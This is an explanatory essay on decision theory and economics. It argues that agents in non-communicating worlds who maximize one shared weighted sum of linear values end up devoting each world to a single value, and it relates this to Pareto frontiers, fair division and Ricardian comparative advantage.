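# Specialization and corner allocations when many worlds maximize one weighted sum of linear values

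## Cooperation between worlds that cannot communicate, and the shared weighted sum

Agents who can never exchange messages, goods or threats may still have reason to help each other. A small literature in decision theory defends this claim. It starts from several cosmological theories that physicists take seriously, on which the universe extends far beyond what anyone on Earth could observe and probably contains a great many other civilizations. Here, a world is a region or universe whose inhabitants control its resources and cannot interact with any other world. A value is a goal that one or more parties hold and that people in any world can promote, such as reducing suffering or creating art. Letters (A, B and so on) label the values.

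Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed that all the cooperating agents should replace their separate goals with a weighted sum of everyone's values, which each agent pursues wherever she is. If the values are linear in resources, the proposal has the odd-looking consequence that all of each world's resources should go to one value.

### Why anyone would cooperate

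Cooperation of this kind requires people to care about what happens elsewhere, and many do. Someone who wants less suffering usually wants less of it everywhere, including in places she will never see, so the choices of distant strangers matter to her and hers may matter to them. But the parties cannot make or enforce a deal, so something else has to link their choices.

One candidate is similarity of reasoning. Oesterheld adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people receive the same letter and each replies C or D without consulting the others. Replying C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other nineteen, while replying D adds $5 to one's own. Each participant therefore earns $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do, yet all twenty get $38 each if they all choose C and only $5 each if they all choose D. A participant who believes the others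 think about such puzzles much as she does should expect their replies to match hers, which makes C look better. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, though when he tried a version of the game on twenty friends, fourteen chose D. Causal decision theorists reject the reasoning because one reply cannot change another, but evidential decision theorists accept it because they judge an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one has chosen it.

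Evidential cooperation in large worlds applies the same reasoning across the universe. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can do one unit of good by her own values or a hundred by the values of people who care about other things. Somewhere else, an art lover who lives amid plenty of art and much suffering faces the reverse choice. If their decisions are correlated, each gains by helping the other's cause.

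Oesterheld illustrates the argument with a short calculation. Suppose that n agents all decide alike, and that each can produce either an amount b for her own value or an amount c for each of k agents picked at random from the n. An agent who helps others should expect all n to do so, and each of them has a k/n chance of including her, so she expects to receive n × (k/n) × c = kc. Helping is better whenever kc exceeds b. Her own value gets no special priority, and it makes no difference whether the people she helps are the ones who help her. Oesterheld admits that the calculation assumes perfect correlation and perfectly symmetrical choices.

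The other candidate is acausal trade, in which agents have models of one another. Each might know the other's source code, for instance, and each adopts the policy of cooperating exactly if the other cooperates. This threatens a regress, since the first agent must predict what the second predicts about the first, though Oesterheld cites work by Barasz and colleagues in which programs sometimes escape it. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) doubts that there is a principled line between acausal trade and evidential cooperation. To know what my choice is evidence of, I have to work out what a similar but not identical agent would decide, while she tries to work out the same about me. He treats evidential cooperation as the case in which similarity replaces mutual simulation, and thinks that humans might manage it, whereas acausal trade is probably feasible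 only for superhuman AI systems.

DiGiovanni (2025) disputes the premise about correlation. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not, which would leave little to trade. The argument for specialization assumes cooperation and concerns what the cooperators should then do.

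### Utility functions, the default outcome and the Pareto frontier

To combine values, we need numbers for them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a party prefers one uncertain prospect to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility (the sum of each outcome's number times its probability). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain how to find these numbers. If someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, we can set these at 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a 70 per cent chance of a banana with a 30 per cent chance of a coconut, a strawberry has utility 0.7. The choice of endpoints is arbitrary, because multiplying all her numbers by a hundred or adding five to each leaves her preferences unchanged.

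Oesterheld's cake example shows what the parties have to settle. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and owns one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and owns three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and owns one strawberry cake. We set the utility of a cake to 1 for each player's less preferred flavour, and for both flavours in player 3's case. If all three keep what they have, their utilities are 3, 3 and 1. This is the default outcome, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Between worlds, it is how far each value is satisfied if every world's inhabitants pursue only their own value.

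Oesterheld mentions a redistribution that makes every player better off. Player 1 gets one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 gets one strawberry cake and player 3 gets two vanilla cakes, for utilities of 5, 4 and 2. If player 1 then swaps her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, her utility rises to 6, and player 3 loses nothing because he likes both kinds equally. After that swap, no further change can help one player without hurting another. The outcomes with this property make up the Pareto frontier. There are many of them, and not all are attractive. For example, giving all six cakes to player 1 is also on the frontier, but players 2 and 3 would do better by not cooperating.

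### Harsanyi's theorem

Why a weighted sum, and not some other way of combining utilities? The usual answer is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each party's preferences obey expected utility theory and that the compromise obeys it as well. Suppose also that the compromise respects unanimity: if every party likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Then the compromise amounts to maximizing

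λ_A U_A + λ_B U_B + …

where U_A is the utility function that goes with value A, and λ_A, its weight, is the number by which it is multiplied in the sum.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs hardly any mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana, as before. An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. Let the compromise scale assign 1 to bananas for both, 0 to coconuts for both, w to a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v to a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.

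Giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is worth aw by unanimity, because Ann is indifferent between her apple and a chance a of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way. By the same reasoning, giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry is worth sv. The remaining unknown is x, the worth of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so neither person prefers one toss to the other. The two tosses must therefore have the same worth in the compromise: ½x = ½aw + ½sv. Hence x = aw + sv, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

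The proof does not determine w and v, and setting the weights is a separate bargaining question. Under the weak form of unanimity above, an agent could even put all the weight on her own utility function, as Oesterheld points out. A stronger form requires the compromise to favour any prospect that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. Every weight must then be positive, but the ratios between them remain undetermined. The weights are also meaningful only relative to the scales of the utility functions. For example, 4 points for strawberry and 1 for vanilla represent Player 2's taste in cake just as well as 400 and 100 do, but adding up the raw numbers would give her a hundred times the influence in the second case.

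Philosophers have disputed both of the theorem's premises. Some accept unanimity about outcomes but not about risky prospects, and others reject expected utility theory. These objections seem less pressing for a compromise between parties who want gains from trade than for a theory of what is morally good, which was Harsanyi's subject. Oesterheld defends unanimity on the grounds that no cooperator would want to give anything up to switch to a prospect that nobody likes better.

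### One sum for every world

The theorem concerns a single compromise, so it does not rule out the agents in each world adopting their own weighted sum, tilted towards their own value. Oesterheld argues that tilting wastes some of the gains from cooperation. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions can each produce either 10 units for their own value or 10.5 for the other's. If both help each other, both end with 10.5. But if each weights her own value at 1.1 and the other's at 1, each compares 11 with 10.5 and keeps her 10, so both lose half a unit. Any tilt, however slight, prevents cooperation when the gain is small enough. Oesterheld was "moderately confident" that tilted weights always fall short of the frontier, but said he had no formal proof.

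Treutlein later supplied one for an important class of cases. The idea is familiar from the economics of exchange. Suppose people in one world could shift resources to gain two units of B while giving up one unit of A, and people in another could gain one unit of A while giving up one unit of B. If both make the shift, the total for A stays the same and the total for B goes up by one. So an outcome is not on the frontier if two worlds could still trade off A against B at different rates. Agents in different worlds stop at the same rate if they maximize the same sum, but not if they maximize different ones.

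Treutlein shows that if everyone maximizes the same sum with positive weights, the outcome is on the Pareto frontier. The converse, that different weights always miss the frontier, holds only if the set of outcomes each world can produce has a smooth boundary. Where the boundary has kinks, he notes, agents can use slightly different weights and still reach the frontier. Linear values produce kinks, so the worlds need not agree exactly on the weights.

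Conversely, if the parties can randomize between outcomes, every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum. Choosing weights is therefore closely related to choosing a point on the frontier. Oesterheld suggested looking for weights that give all the cooperators the same gains.

### What "linear" assumes

A linear value is one for which each further unit of resources in a given world adds the same amount, and for which the amounts add up across worlds. In symbols, if the people of world 1 devote x₁ units of resources to A, those of world 2 devote x₂, and so on, then

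U_A = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

where a₁ is A's productivity in world 1, meaning how much of A one unit of resources yields there. This packs two assumptions into one word, and a value can satisfy either without the other.

Constant returns means that within a single world, the thousandth unit of resources is assumed to do as much good as the first. In one of Treutlein's examples, the value held by a character called Bob violates this assumption. Spending y units on Bob's value in one world yields √(2y), so the first unit adds about 1.41 and the second only 0.59. But his utility is still the sum of what the two worlds in the example produce for him.

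Additivity, which Treutlein calls additive separability, is the assumption that a utility function is a sum of contributions, one from each world, and that each contribution depends only on what people do in that world. Total welfare is additive, and it also has constant returns as long as each further unit of resources supports the same number of equally happy lives. It can therefore serve as the standard case of a linear value.

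Average welfare across all worlds is not additive. Suppose the people of one world can add ten inhabitants, each with a welfare of 6, and ninety other people exist across all worlds. The newcomers raise the overall average to 4.2 if the other ninety have an average welfare of 4, but lower it to 7.8 if the ninety have an average of 8. Judged by the average, whether the addition is good or bad therefore depends on facts about worlds that nobody in that world can observe, whereas total welfare rises by 60 in both cases.

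Oesterheld considers additivity a natural assumption here because people in different worlds cannot interfere with each other's actions. But their values may still not be additive. He gives the counterexample of wanting someone, somewhere, to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture in mathematics. A second proof would add nothing, so an agent with spare resources cannot tell whether working on the problem would help. The same difficulty arises for values with diminishing returns to the total amount of some good across all worlds.

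Additivity has a large practical advantage for agents who cannot communicate. If every U is a sum of contributions from separate worlds, so is any weighted sum of them, and its terms can be grouped by world. The people in each world can then maximize their own group of terms without knowing what people in other worlds are doing. Constant returns simplify that local problem further, because one more unit of resources devoted to A in world 1 always adds λ_A a₁ to the shared sum, however much they have already devoted to A.

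## Why a linear sum gives each world to a single value

### One separate choice per world

Suppose for now that there are only two values, both linear. The people of World 1 have r₁ units of resources. As before, they devote x₁ of them to A, with productivity a₁. The remaining y₁ go to B, with productivity b₁. Grouped by world, the shared sum is

(λ_A a₁x₁ + λ_B b₁y₁) + (λ_A a₂x₂ + λ_B b₂y₂) + …

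Since nobody can move resources between worlds, the people in each world only have to make their own bracket as large as possible.

In World 1, whatever does not go to A goes to B, so y₁ = r₁ − x₁. Putting this into the first bracket gives

λ_B b₁r₁ + (λ_A a₁ − λ_B b₁)x₁.

The first term is fixed. The second grows with x₁ if λ_A a₁ is larger than λ_B b₁, so the best choice is to spend all r₁ units on A. If λ_A a₁ is smaller, every unit spent on A lowers the total, so the best choice is to spend nothing on A. Returns are constant, so moving the last unit from B to A changes the total by as much as moving the first. If the two products are equal, every way of dividing the resources gives the same total.

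The argument is much the same with more values. A value's score in a world is its weight times its productivity there. If people spread their resources over several values, the average contribution per unit is the average of those values' scores, weighted by the share of resources each receives, so it cannot exceed the highest score. For example, if three values have scores of 6, 5 and 2, spending 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the resources on them yields 4.9 per unit, whereas spending everything on the first yields 6.

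With two values, we can put the condition as a comparison of ratios. People in World 1 should spend everything on A if

λ_A/λ_B > b₁/a₁

and everything on B if the inequality points the other way. The right-hand side is World 1's critical ratio, the weight ratio at which its people are indifferent between the two values. The amount of resources r₁ has dropped out, so a rich world and a poor one with the same productivities should specialize in the same value.

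Because the values are additive, people need only the weights and their own productivities to apply this rule. But a sensible choice of weights may well depend on what the other worlds are like. People must also measure each value in the same units everywhere. If people in one world count happy lives and people in another count happy years, they are not using the same sum, even with the same λ.

### The two-world example

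In this example, two worlds each have one unit of resources. In World 1 that unit yields 10 for A or 8 for B, and in World 2 it yields 1 for A or 4 for B. The critical ratio is 8/10 = 0.8 in World 1 and 4/1 = 4 in World 2. These two numbers divide the possible weight ratios into three ranges.

| Weight ratio λ_A/λ_B | World 1 spends on | World 2 spends on | Totals for (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 4 | A | A | (11, 0) |
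| between 0.8 and 4 | A | B | (10, 4) |
| below 0.8 | B | B | (0, 12) |

If A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, the weighted scores might be 20 for A and 8 for B in World 1, and 2 for A and 4 for B in World 2. Each world goes to the value with the higher score, so World 1 goes to A and World 2 to B, for a sum of 2 × 10 + 4 = 24. Giving both worlds to A would yield 22, and giving both to B would yield 12.

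World 1 is more productive for both values and could produce twice as much B as World 2. But using World 1 for B means giving up 10 units of A, compared with only one for World 2. The allocation therefore depends on comparative advantage, the ratio between a world's two productivities relative to the same ratio elsewhere.

### Building the frontier by ordering the worlds

The same example shows how to construct the whole Pareto frontier without trying any weights. With both worlds devoted to A, the totals are (11, 0). To get some B with the least loss of A, World 2 should switch first, because it yields 4 units of B for each unit of A given up, while World 1 yields only 0.8. As World 2's people move resources from A to B, the totals move in a straight line from (11, 0) to (10, 4), where World 2 has nothing left to switch. Any further B has to come from World 1 at the lower rate, so the totals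 then move along a second, flatter line from (10, 4) to (0, 12).

These two lines are the flat faces of the frontier, and their three endpoints are its corners. Switching the worlds in the opposite order would pass through (1, 8), with World 1 devoted to B and World 2 to A. That is wasteful because the frontier point (5, 8) has as much B and four more units of A.

Each flat face corresponds to one critical weight ratio. If the ratio is exactly 0.8, for example with weights of 0.8 and 1, then (10, 4), (5, 8), (0, 12) and every point between them score 12. The rule then doesn't determine what World 1 should do. To reach (5, 8), its people would need to know to spend half their resources on each value, and the weights don't specify that.

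Economists who study fair division know this construction well, with objects in place of worlds and people in place of values. In *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019) consider people with additive utilities who divide a set of objects and can own fractions of them. A division is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some positive weights, each object goes only to people for whom weight times value is highest. So even points in the middle of a flat face obey the rule for some weights.

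For two people, they sort the objects by the ratio of the first person's value to the second's, from highest to lowest. In any efficient division, the first person gets everything up to some place in the list, the second gets everything after it, and the two share at most the one object at the boundary. In one of their examples, Alice values a farm at 4, a house at 2.5 and a car at 1, while Bob values them at 1.25, 2 and 5. The ratios are 3.2, 1.25 and 0.2, so it is efficient for Alice to have the farm, for Bob to have the car and for them to share the house. If Alice values the house at 25 instead, its ratio rises to 12.5 and it moves to the top of the list. It is then inefficient for her to own the whole farm while Bob owns part of the house, because both would gain if she gave him a fifth of the farm for a tenth of the house. She would gain 2.5 and lose 0.8, and he would gain 0.25 and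 lose 0.2.

If m worlds all have different critical ratios, the boundary can fall in m + 1 places in the list. The frontier therefore has m + 1 corners, joined by m flat faces.

### Specialized worlds, corners of the frontier and winning everything

The combined outcome is a corner of the frontier only if people in each world spend everything on a single value and the right worlds specialize in the right values. At (1, 8), both worlds specialize completely and the outcome is still inefficient. With ten worlds and two values, there are 1,024 ways for every world to specialize, but if the critical ratios all differ, only 11 of them produce an outcome on the frontier.

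The third claim is that one value receives everything. This happens at (11, 0) and (0, 12), but not at (10, 4), where each world is devoted entirely to one value but both values receive something. A receives everything only if the weight ratio exceeds the critical ratio of every world, including the one where A is at its greatest disadvantage.

The distinction bears on a familiar complaint about utilitarianism. Suppose that Alice gets 1 unit of utility from each kilogram of some good and Bob gets 2. A weighted sum then either gives all of it to one of them or ranks every split equally. The blog post *Total utilitarianism is fine* dismisses the complaint, arguing that the problem lies in the assumed utility functions because real people have diminishing returns. But even with constant returns, the complaint describes a special case, because a single good is like a single world or a set of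 worlds that all have the same critical ratio. Two copies of World 1 would both switch from A to B at 0.8, and the frontier would be a straight line from (20, 0) to (0, 16) with no corner in between. When worlds differ in what they are relatively good at, the frontier has corners at which both values receive something, though the parties may still be unhappy with their shares there.

### More than two values

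With three or more values, the worlds no longer have a single ordering, and checking the values two at a time is not enough. Suppose that three worlds each have one unit of resources and the following productivities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| World 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| World 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

If World 1 serves A, World 2 serves B and World 3 serves C, each value receives 1. No exchange between two of the values can improve on this. For example, if people in World 1 move resources from A to B, they produce two units of B for each unit of A they give up, but replacing that unit of A in World 2 requires giving up four units of B. But if all three worlds switch, with World 1 serving B, World 2 serving C and World 3 serving A, every value receives 2.

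The weights show that the first arrangement is inefficient. For it to maximize a weighted sum, λ_A would have to be at least twice λ_B, λ_B at least twice λ_C, and λ_C at least twice λ_A, which is impossible for positive numbers. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi prove that, in general, suitable weights exist exactly when there is no profitable exchange around a circle of any length, provided that no object goes to someone who has no use for it while others want it.

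An assignment is a world–value pair in which the world's people spend something on the value. If every world specializes, there is one assignment per world. With n values, any Pareto-optimal payoff can be reached with at most n − 1 extra assignments, so five values spread over a million worlds would require at most four worlds to divide their resources. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) derived this result in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* for objects that everyone likes or that everyone dislikes, and Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi extended it to mixtures of the two. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019), a follow-up by Segal-Halevi, counts extra assignments in the same way, so a world that divides its resources between two values adds one and a world that divides them among three adds two.

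The proof works by removing loops. We draw a dot for each of the m worlds and each of the n values, and a line from a world to a value whenever people there spend something on it. Suppose some of the lines form a closed loop. Every world on the loop then divides its resources between at least two values, so its people can shift a little from one to the other. We can size these shifts so that every value on the loop except one gains from one neighbouring world exactly what it loses from the other. If the remaining value gains overall, the original allocation was not on the frontier. The same is true if it loses overall, because reversing every shift turns the loss into a gain.

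For an allocation on the frontier, the remaining value must therefore break even too, so the shifts change nobody's total. People can keep making them until some world stops spending on one of its values, which removes a line and breaks the loop. Repeating this removes every loop. A network of m + n dots without loops has at most m + n − 1 lines. Each world needs at least one line, which accounts for m of them and leaves at most n − 1 extra.

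In the two-world example, dividing both worlds equally between A and B gives (5.5, 6), and the four lines form a loop. If World 2 moves its half unit from A to B and World 1 moves a quarter of a unit from B to A, B stays at 6 and A rises to 7.5. Only World 1 still divides its resources after these shifts.

The bound cannot be lowered in general. For example, if two worlds are equally productive for all three values and every value is to receive the same amount, each value must get two-thirds of a world's resources, so both worlds have to divide theirs. But often less sharing is needed. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi examined 391 problems that people had entered on Spliddit, a website for fair division, with up to four people and ten objects. They looked for efficient allocations in which each of the n people received at least 1/n of the total value by their own valuation. About half of the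 two-person problems had one with no shared objects. Fewer than 20 per cent of the three-person problems and fewer than 5 per cent of the four-person problems required the maximum number of sharings.

Worlds that cannot communicate may choose incompatible allocations. The bound guarantees that some allocation with few divided worlds reaches the payoff, but when several worlds have the same critical ratio, many other allocations reach it too. Treutlein gives an example with two players, each of whom can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, including pairs with a negative number. They aim for a total of (1, 1), and the default is (0, 0). They succeed if both produce (0.5, 0.5), or if one produces (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). But if one produces (2, −1) and the other (0.5, 0.5), the total is (2.5, −0.5), which leaves the second player worse off than without the compromise.

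Treutlein proves that if utilities are additive across worlds, such mismatches always stay on the frontier, so they distort the distribution without reducing efficiency. He also thinks the problem is unlikely to arise in practice, because two worlds' own frontiers would need straight stretches with exactly the same slope. This is less reassuring for linear values. With two values, each world's own frontier is a single straight line, so the problem only requires two worlds to share a critical ratio. In a universe large enough to contain near-copies of our civilization, some presumably do, at least approximately. The copies couldn't agree on which of them should divide its resources. They could all divide their resources in the same proportion, but then many worlds would be divided instead of a few. Or each could choose a value by lottery and specialize in it, which would come close to the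 intended totals if there were many copies.

### The same result in linear programming

Maximizing the shared sum is a simple linear program, which is a problem of maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints. In the two-world example, the choices are World 1's spending on A and World 2's spending on A, each between 0 and 1. The possible pairs form a square, and its four corners are the four ways for both worlds to specialize. A linear expression on a flat-sided shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, or vertex, though other points may tie with that corner if the expression has the same value along an entire edge. This is the textbook explanation for why the sum leads to specialization.

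The n − 1 bound has a counterpart here. Instead of fixing weights, we could maximize the total for A while requiring that B receive at least 6. This requirement cuts a piece off the square and creates new vertices along the cut, where one of the worlds divides its resources. At the best of these vertices, World 2 spends everything on B and World 1 spends a quarter of its resources on B, for totals of (7.5, 6). With n values there are n − 1 minimum requirements, one for each value other than A, and each allows at most one more assignment at a vertex.

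The trade-off between A and B at this solution determines the ratio of their weights. Near the solution, requiring one more unit of B would reduce A by 10/8 = 1.25 units. A unit of B is therefore worth 1.25 times as much as a unit of A, so the weight ratio λ_A/λ_B is 0.8, which is the critical ratio of the world divided between the two values.

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi mention an unpublished 1998 manuscript in which Wilson used linear programming to show that n people can divide a set of goods so that all have the same utility, as high as possible, with at most n − 1 sharings.

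### Dividing a cake

Mathematicians have long studied a version of the problem with infinitely small objects, in which people with different tastes divide a cake that has frosting in some places and chocolate in others. The value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts, and each crumb is like a tiny world. For given weights, the efficient division gives each crumb to the person for whom weight times value per gram is highest.

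In a column on cake division, Gale (1993) describes a result that Dubins and Spanier published in 1961. Suppose that any piece of value can be cut into smaller ones, so that the cake has no indivisible part that everyone wants. Then the cake can be cut into n pieces that all n people regard as exactly equal. The proof uses Lyapunov's theorem that the set of value combinations that pieces of such a cake can have is convex, which means that if two combinations are possible, so is every mixture of them. Similarly, when worlds are very small and numerous, an allocation can reach a point in the middle of a flat face without dividing any world. If World 1 were a thousand little worlds with the same productivities, 250 of them could specialize in B and 750 in A.

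Equal pieces can be inefficient, though. Gale imagines two people sharing a loaf of bread that is symmetrical about its middle. Cutting it in half gives each person half by both their standards. But if only one of them likes crust, both do better when that person takes the two ends and the other takes the middle. Dividing each world equally between A and B has the same defect. It yields (5.5, 6), half of what each value could get from both worlds together, and we have seen that (7.5, 6) is better for A and no worse for B.

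Weller (1985), in *Fair division of a measurable space*, proved that a cake can always be divided in a way that is both Pareto optimal and fair in the sense that nobody prefers someone else's piece to her own. For objects that people can share, Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi show that such a division among n people needs at most n − 1 sharings.

In the two-world example, this standard requires at least 5.5 for A and 6 for B. None of the three corners meets it, because B receives only 4 at (10, 4) and one value receives nothing at each of the others. The frontier points from (7.5, 6) to (5.5, 7.6) meet it, and all of them require the people of World 1 to divide their resources between the two values. But the standard treats the cake as common property to which everyone has an equal claim. People in separate worlds start out controlling their own resources, so an envy-free division could leave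 some of them with less than they would have had by default.

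## Where the gains from specialization come from

The Pareto frontier depends only on how productive the worlds are, so it is the same whoever lives in them. Whether anyone gains by moving to the frontier depends on the default outcome, which depends on who lives where.

### People in the wrong place

Suppose two worlds have one unit of resources each. In World 1, where the holders of value A live, a unit yields 1 for A or 3 for B. In World 2, where the holders of value B live, it yields 3 for A or 1 for B. This swap example has four allocations in which both worlds specialize.

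| World 1 spends on | World 2 spends on | Totals for (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A (default) | B (default) | (1, 1) |
| B | A | (3, 3) |
| A | A | (4, 0) |
| B | B | (0, 4) |

Each value receives 1 if everyone serves her own value, and 3 if the two populations serve each other's value instead. The critical ratios are 3 in World 1 and 1/3 in World 2, so any weight ratio between 1/3 and 3 leads to (3, 3).

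If the two populations swap worlds, A's holders live in World 2 and produce 3 for A, while B's holders live in World 1 and produce 3 for B. The default is already (3, 3), and maximizing the shared sum with equal weights doesn't change what anyone produces. Cooperation therefore adds nothing, even though the worlds differ as much as they did in the original example and complete specialization is still efficient.

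To find the general condition, suppose that A's holders live in World 1 and B's in World 2. People in World 1 move a small amount of resources, ε, from A to B, and people in World 2 move t times as much from B to A. A loses a₁ε and gains ta₂ε. B gains b₁ε and loses tb₂ε. Both totals rise if

a₁/a₂ < t < b₁/b₂.

Such a t exists exactly when World 1 has the higher critical ratio (b₁/a₁ > b₂/a₂), so the people who care about A must live in the world that is comparatively better at producing B. In the swap example, any t between 1/3 and 3 benefits both sides.

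If the two worlds have the same critical ratio, no t satisfies the condition, so they have nothing to gain from cooperation even if one is far richer than the other. Suppose that World 2 yielded 2 for A or 6 for B, twice as much as World 1 in each case. The default would be (1, 6), and each further unit of A would require giving up three units of B in either world. The frontier would be a straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 9), and the default would lie on it.

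With many worlds and two values, the default is efficient only if every world where A's holders live has a critical ratio no higher than that of every world where B's holders live. If ten worlds all have different critical ratios and each value's holders live in five of them, only one of the 252 ways to distribute the populations leaves nothing to gain. So if people's values have nothing to do with what their worlds are good at, some gain almost certainly exists.

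The size of the gain depends on how many agents are badly placed. *Acausal Trade*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes two agents, one whose goal mostly requires time and one whose goal mostly requires space. Either may be in a universe with plenty of time or in one with plenty of space. An agent in the wrong kind of universe can do little for its own goal but a great deal for the other agent's. The entry gives no numbers, but suppose that resources yield 3 in a suitable universe and 1 in an unsuitable one. If every agent is in an unsuitable universe, cooperation triples the average yield, as in the swap example. If half of the agents with each goal are, the default average is 2, and cooperation raises it to 3. In general, if a share m of the agents with each goal is badly placed, the default average is 3 − 2m, and cooperation adds 2m.

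The real value of m is hard to estimate. Creatures may tend to value what their surroundings readily supply, which would make m small. But people could also become badly placed over time. Oesterheld's art lover, for example, lives amid plenty of art and much suffering, but her world may once have been an excellent place to promote art, until people there used up the easy opportunities.

### Diminishing returns as a separate source

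That explanation relies on diminishing returns, which Treutlein uses to motivate cooperation. He argues that if pursuing a goal in one universe has diminishing returns and agents care about other universes too, they may benefit from pursuing a mixture of everyone's goals in all universes.

Dividing resources between values can produce gains even when the worlds are identical, as long as returns diminish. For example, the first half unit of resources spent on a value in each world might yield 2, and the second half unit only 1. If people in each world spend everything on their own value, the totals are (3, 3). If they divide their resources equally between the two values, each value receives 2 from each world, and the totals are (4, 4). With constant returns, the second half unit would also yield 2, so the totals would be (4, 4) either way.

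The two sources of gains lead to opposite recommendations. When people live in worlds poorly suited to their own values and returns are constant, they should concentrate on one value, often not their own. When worlds are alike and returns diminish, people everywhere should diversify. The case for devoting a whole world to one value therefore has to rest on differences between worlds. Real worlds might well both differ and have diminishing returns, and how much returns must diminish before specialization stops being the best choice is a separate question.

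### A market between universes

*Universes can specialize* (Stein-Perlman, 2026), a short LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to the future of our universe. Suppose you have a linear utility function and can best serve it here by producing as many "widgets" as possible. Our universe may be a poor place to make widgets. Others, perhaps with quite different laws of physics, may be much better suited to your values, while ours may be comparatively good at producing something else, which Stein-Perlman calls "diamonds". Nobody can send messages between universes, but he thinks a civilization with mature technology could simulate other universes to learn what the cooperators there value. He concludes that if cooperation goes well, people will fill most of our universe with diamonds, whether or not anyone here cares for them.

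He does not present the idea as new. DiGiovanni told him off the cuff that people working on acausal trade probably already treated comparative advantage as a baseline policy, though other considerations might justify departing from it. Emery Cooper, another expert he asked, expected goods that serve several values at once to matter a great deal. But she also found it plausible that universes with different physics would have strong comparative advantages and should specialize considerably.

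One reader objected that the division of labour depends on moving goods from where people make them to where other people want them. Stein-Perlman replied that the argument depends on caring about goods in other universes, as he does. This seems right for anyone who wants more art or less suffering everywhere, but it gives someone who cares only about their own universe no reason to cooperate. Stein-Perlman also grants that trade would be pointless if everyone's preferences converged.

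Stein-Perlman says gains could also come from disagreements about the universes themselves, because people may give different universes different weights. The linear model can accommodate this. Suppose two worlds are physically identical, with A's holders living in World 1 and B's holders in World 2. A's holders care three times as much about what happens in World 2 as in World 1, and B's holders care three times as much about what happens in World 1 as in World 2. Measured by what each side cares about, the productivities are the same as in the swap example.

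The post describes the potential gains as "astronomical", but a universe that is astronomically better than ours at producing what we want may also be astronomically better at producing what its own inhabitants want, which would limit our gains. Suppose that World 2 in the swap example were a million times more productive, yielding 3 million for A or 1 million for B. If the people of World 1 spend everything on B, they add 3 units. In return, the people of World 2 can give up at most 3 units of B without losing out. That frees three millionths of their resources, which yield 9 for A. A's total can therefore rise from 1 to at most 9, the same limit as if World 2 were only three times as productive as in the original example.

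The limit of nine is World 1's critical ratio (3) divided by World 2's (1/3). With equal weights, maximizing the shared sum would give A 3 million units and leave B with 3 instead of a million. Two such worlds can both gain astronomically only if their critical ratios differ astronomically. Different laws of physics might produce such differences, but Stein-Perlman doesn't estimate their size.

### Ricardo's cloth and wine

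The idea of comparative advantage goes back to a passage in David Ricardo's *Principles* of 1817. Keen and Day quote it while attacking the theory in *The Deliberate Deception in Ricardo's Defence of Comparative Advantage*. In Ricardo's example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to produce a certain quantity of cloth and 120 for a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it needs less labour for both.

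Even so, both countries can gain. If England moves 120 men from wine to cloth, it gives up one unit of wine and makes 1.2 units of cloth. If Portugal moves 90 men from cloth to wine, it gives up one unit of cloth and makes 1.125 units of wine. They can then exchange one unit of cloth for one of wine. England ends up with as much wine as before and 0.2 more units of cloth, and Portugal with as much cloth as before and 0.125 more units of wine.

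J. W. Mason (2026), in *Comparative Advantage Revisited*, states the general result that two countries using only labour can both obtain more than they could alone, unless the labour requirements of the goods are in exactly the same proportion in both countries.

For worlds with linear values, different proportions are necessary but not sufficient for gains from specialization. Ricardo's English and Portuguese want both cloth and wine, so each country has a use for what the other has a comparative advantage in making. If the English wanted only cloth and the Portuguese only wine, they would have no reason to trade, though the labour figures would be the same. If the English wanted only wine and the Portuguese only cloth, each country would do best to make what the other wanted, as in the swap example.

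### Prices and weights

Stein-Perlman himself doubts that the comparison with a market is quite right, because cooperators might adopt an aggregate utility function instead of trading. He adds in a footnote that comparative advantage "may not matter" in that case, especially if the function is roughly linear.

With two values, comparative advantage still matters to the shared sum. The critical ratios rank the worlds by comparative advantage, and the weights determine the cut-off. People who know the weights need not compare their world with any other, just as a producer who knows the market prices need not study foreign factories. Each producer makes whatever earns most, and production still follows comparative advantage.

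The footnote is right in another respect. If the weight ratio exceeds every world's critical ratio, people in every world should serve A, even in the world that is comparatively best at B. This could not happen through voluntary trade, because B's holders could always refuse to trade and spend their own resources on B. Maximizing the weighted sum does not protect them in this way, because it does not require that a value's holders receive as much as they give.

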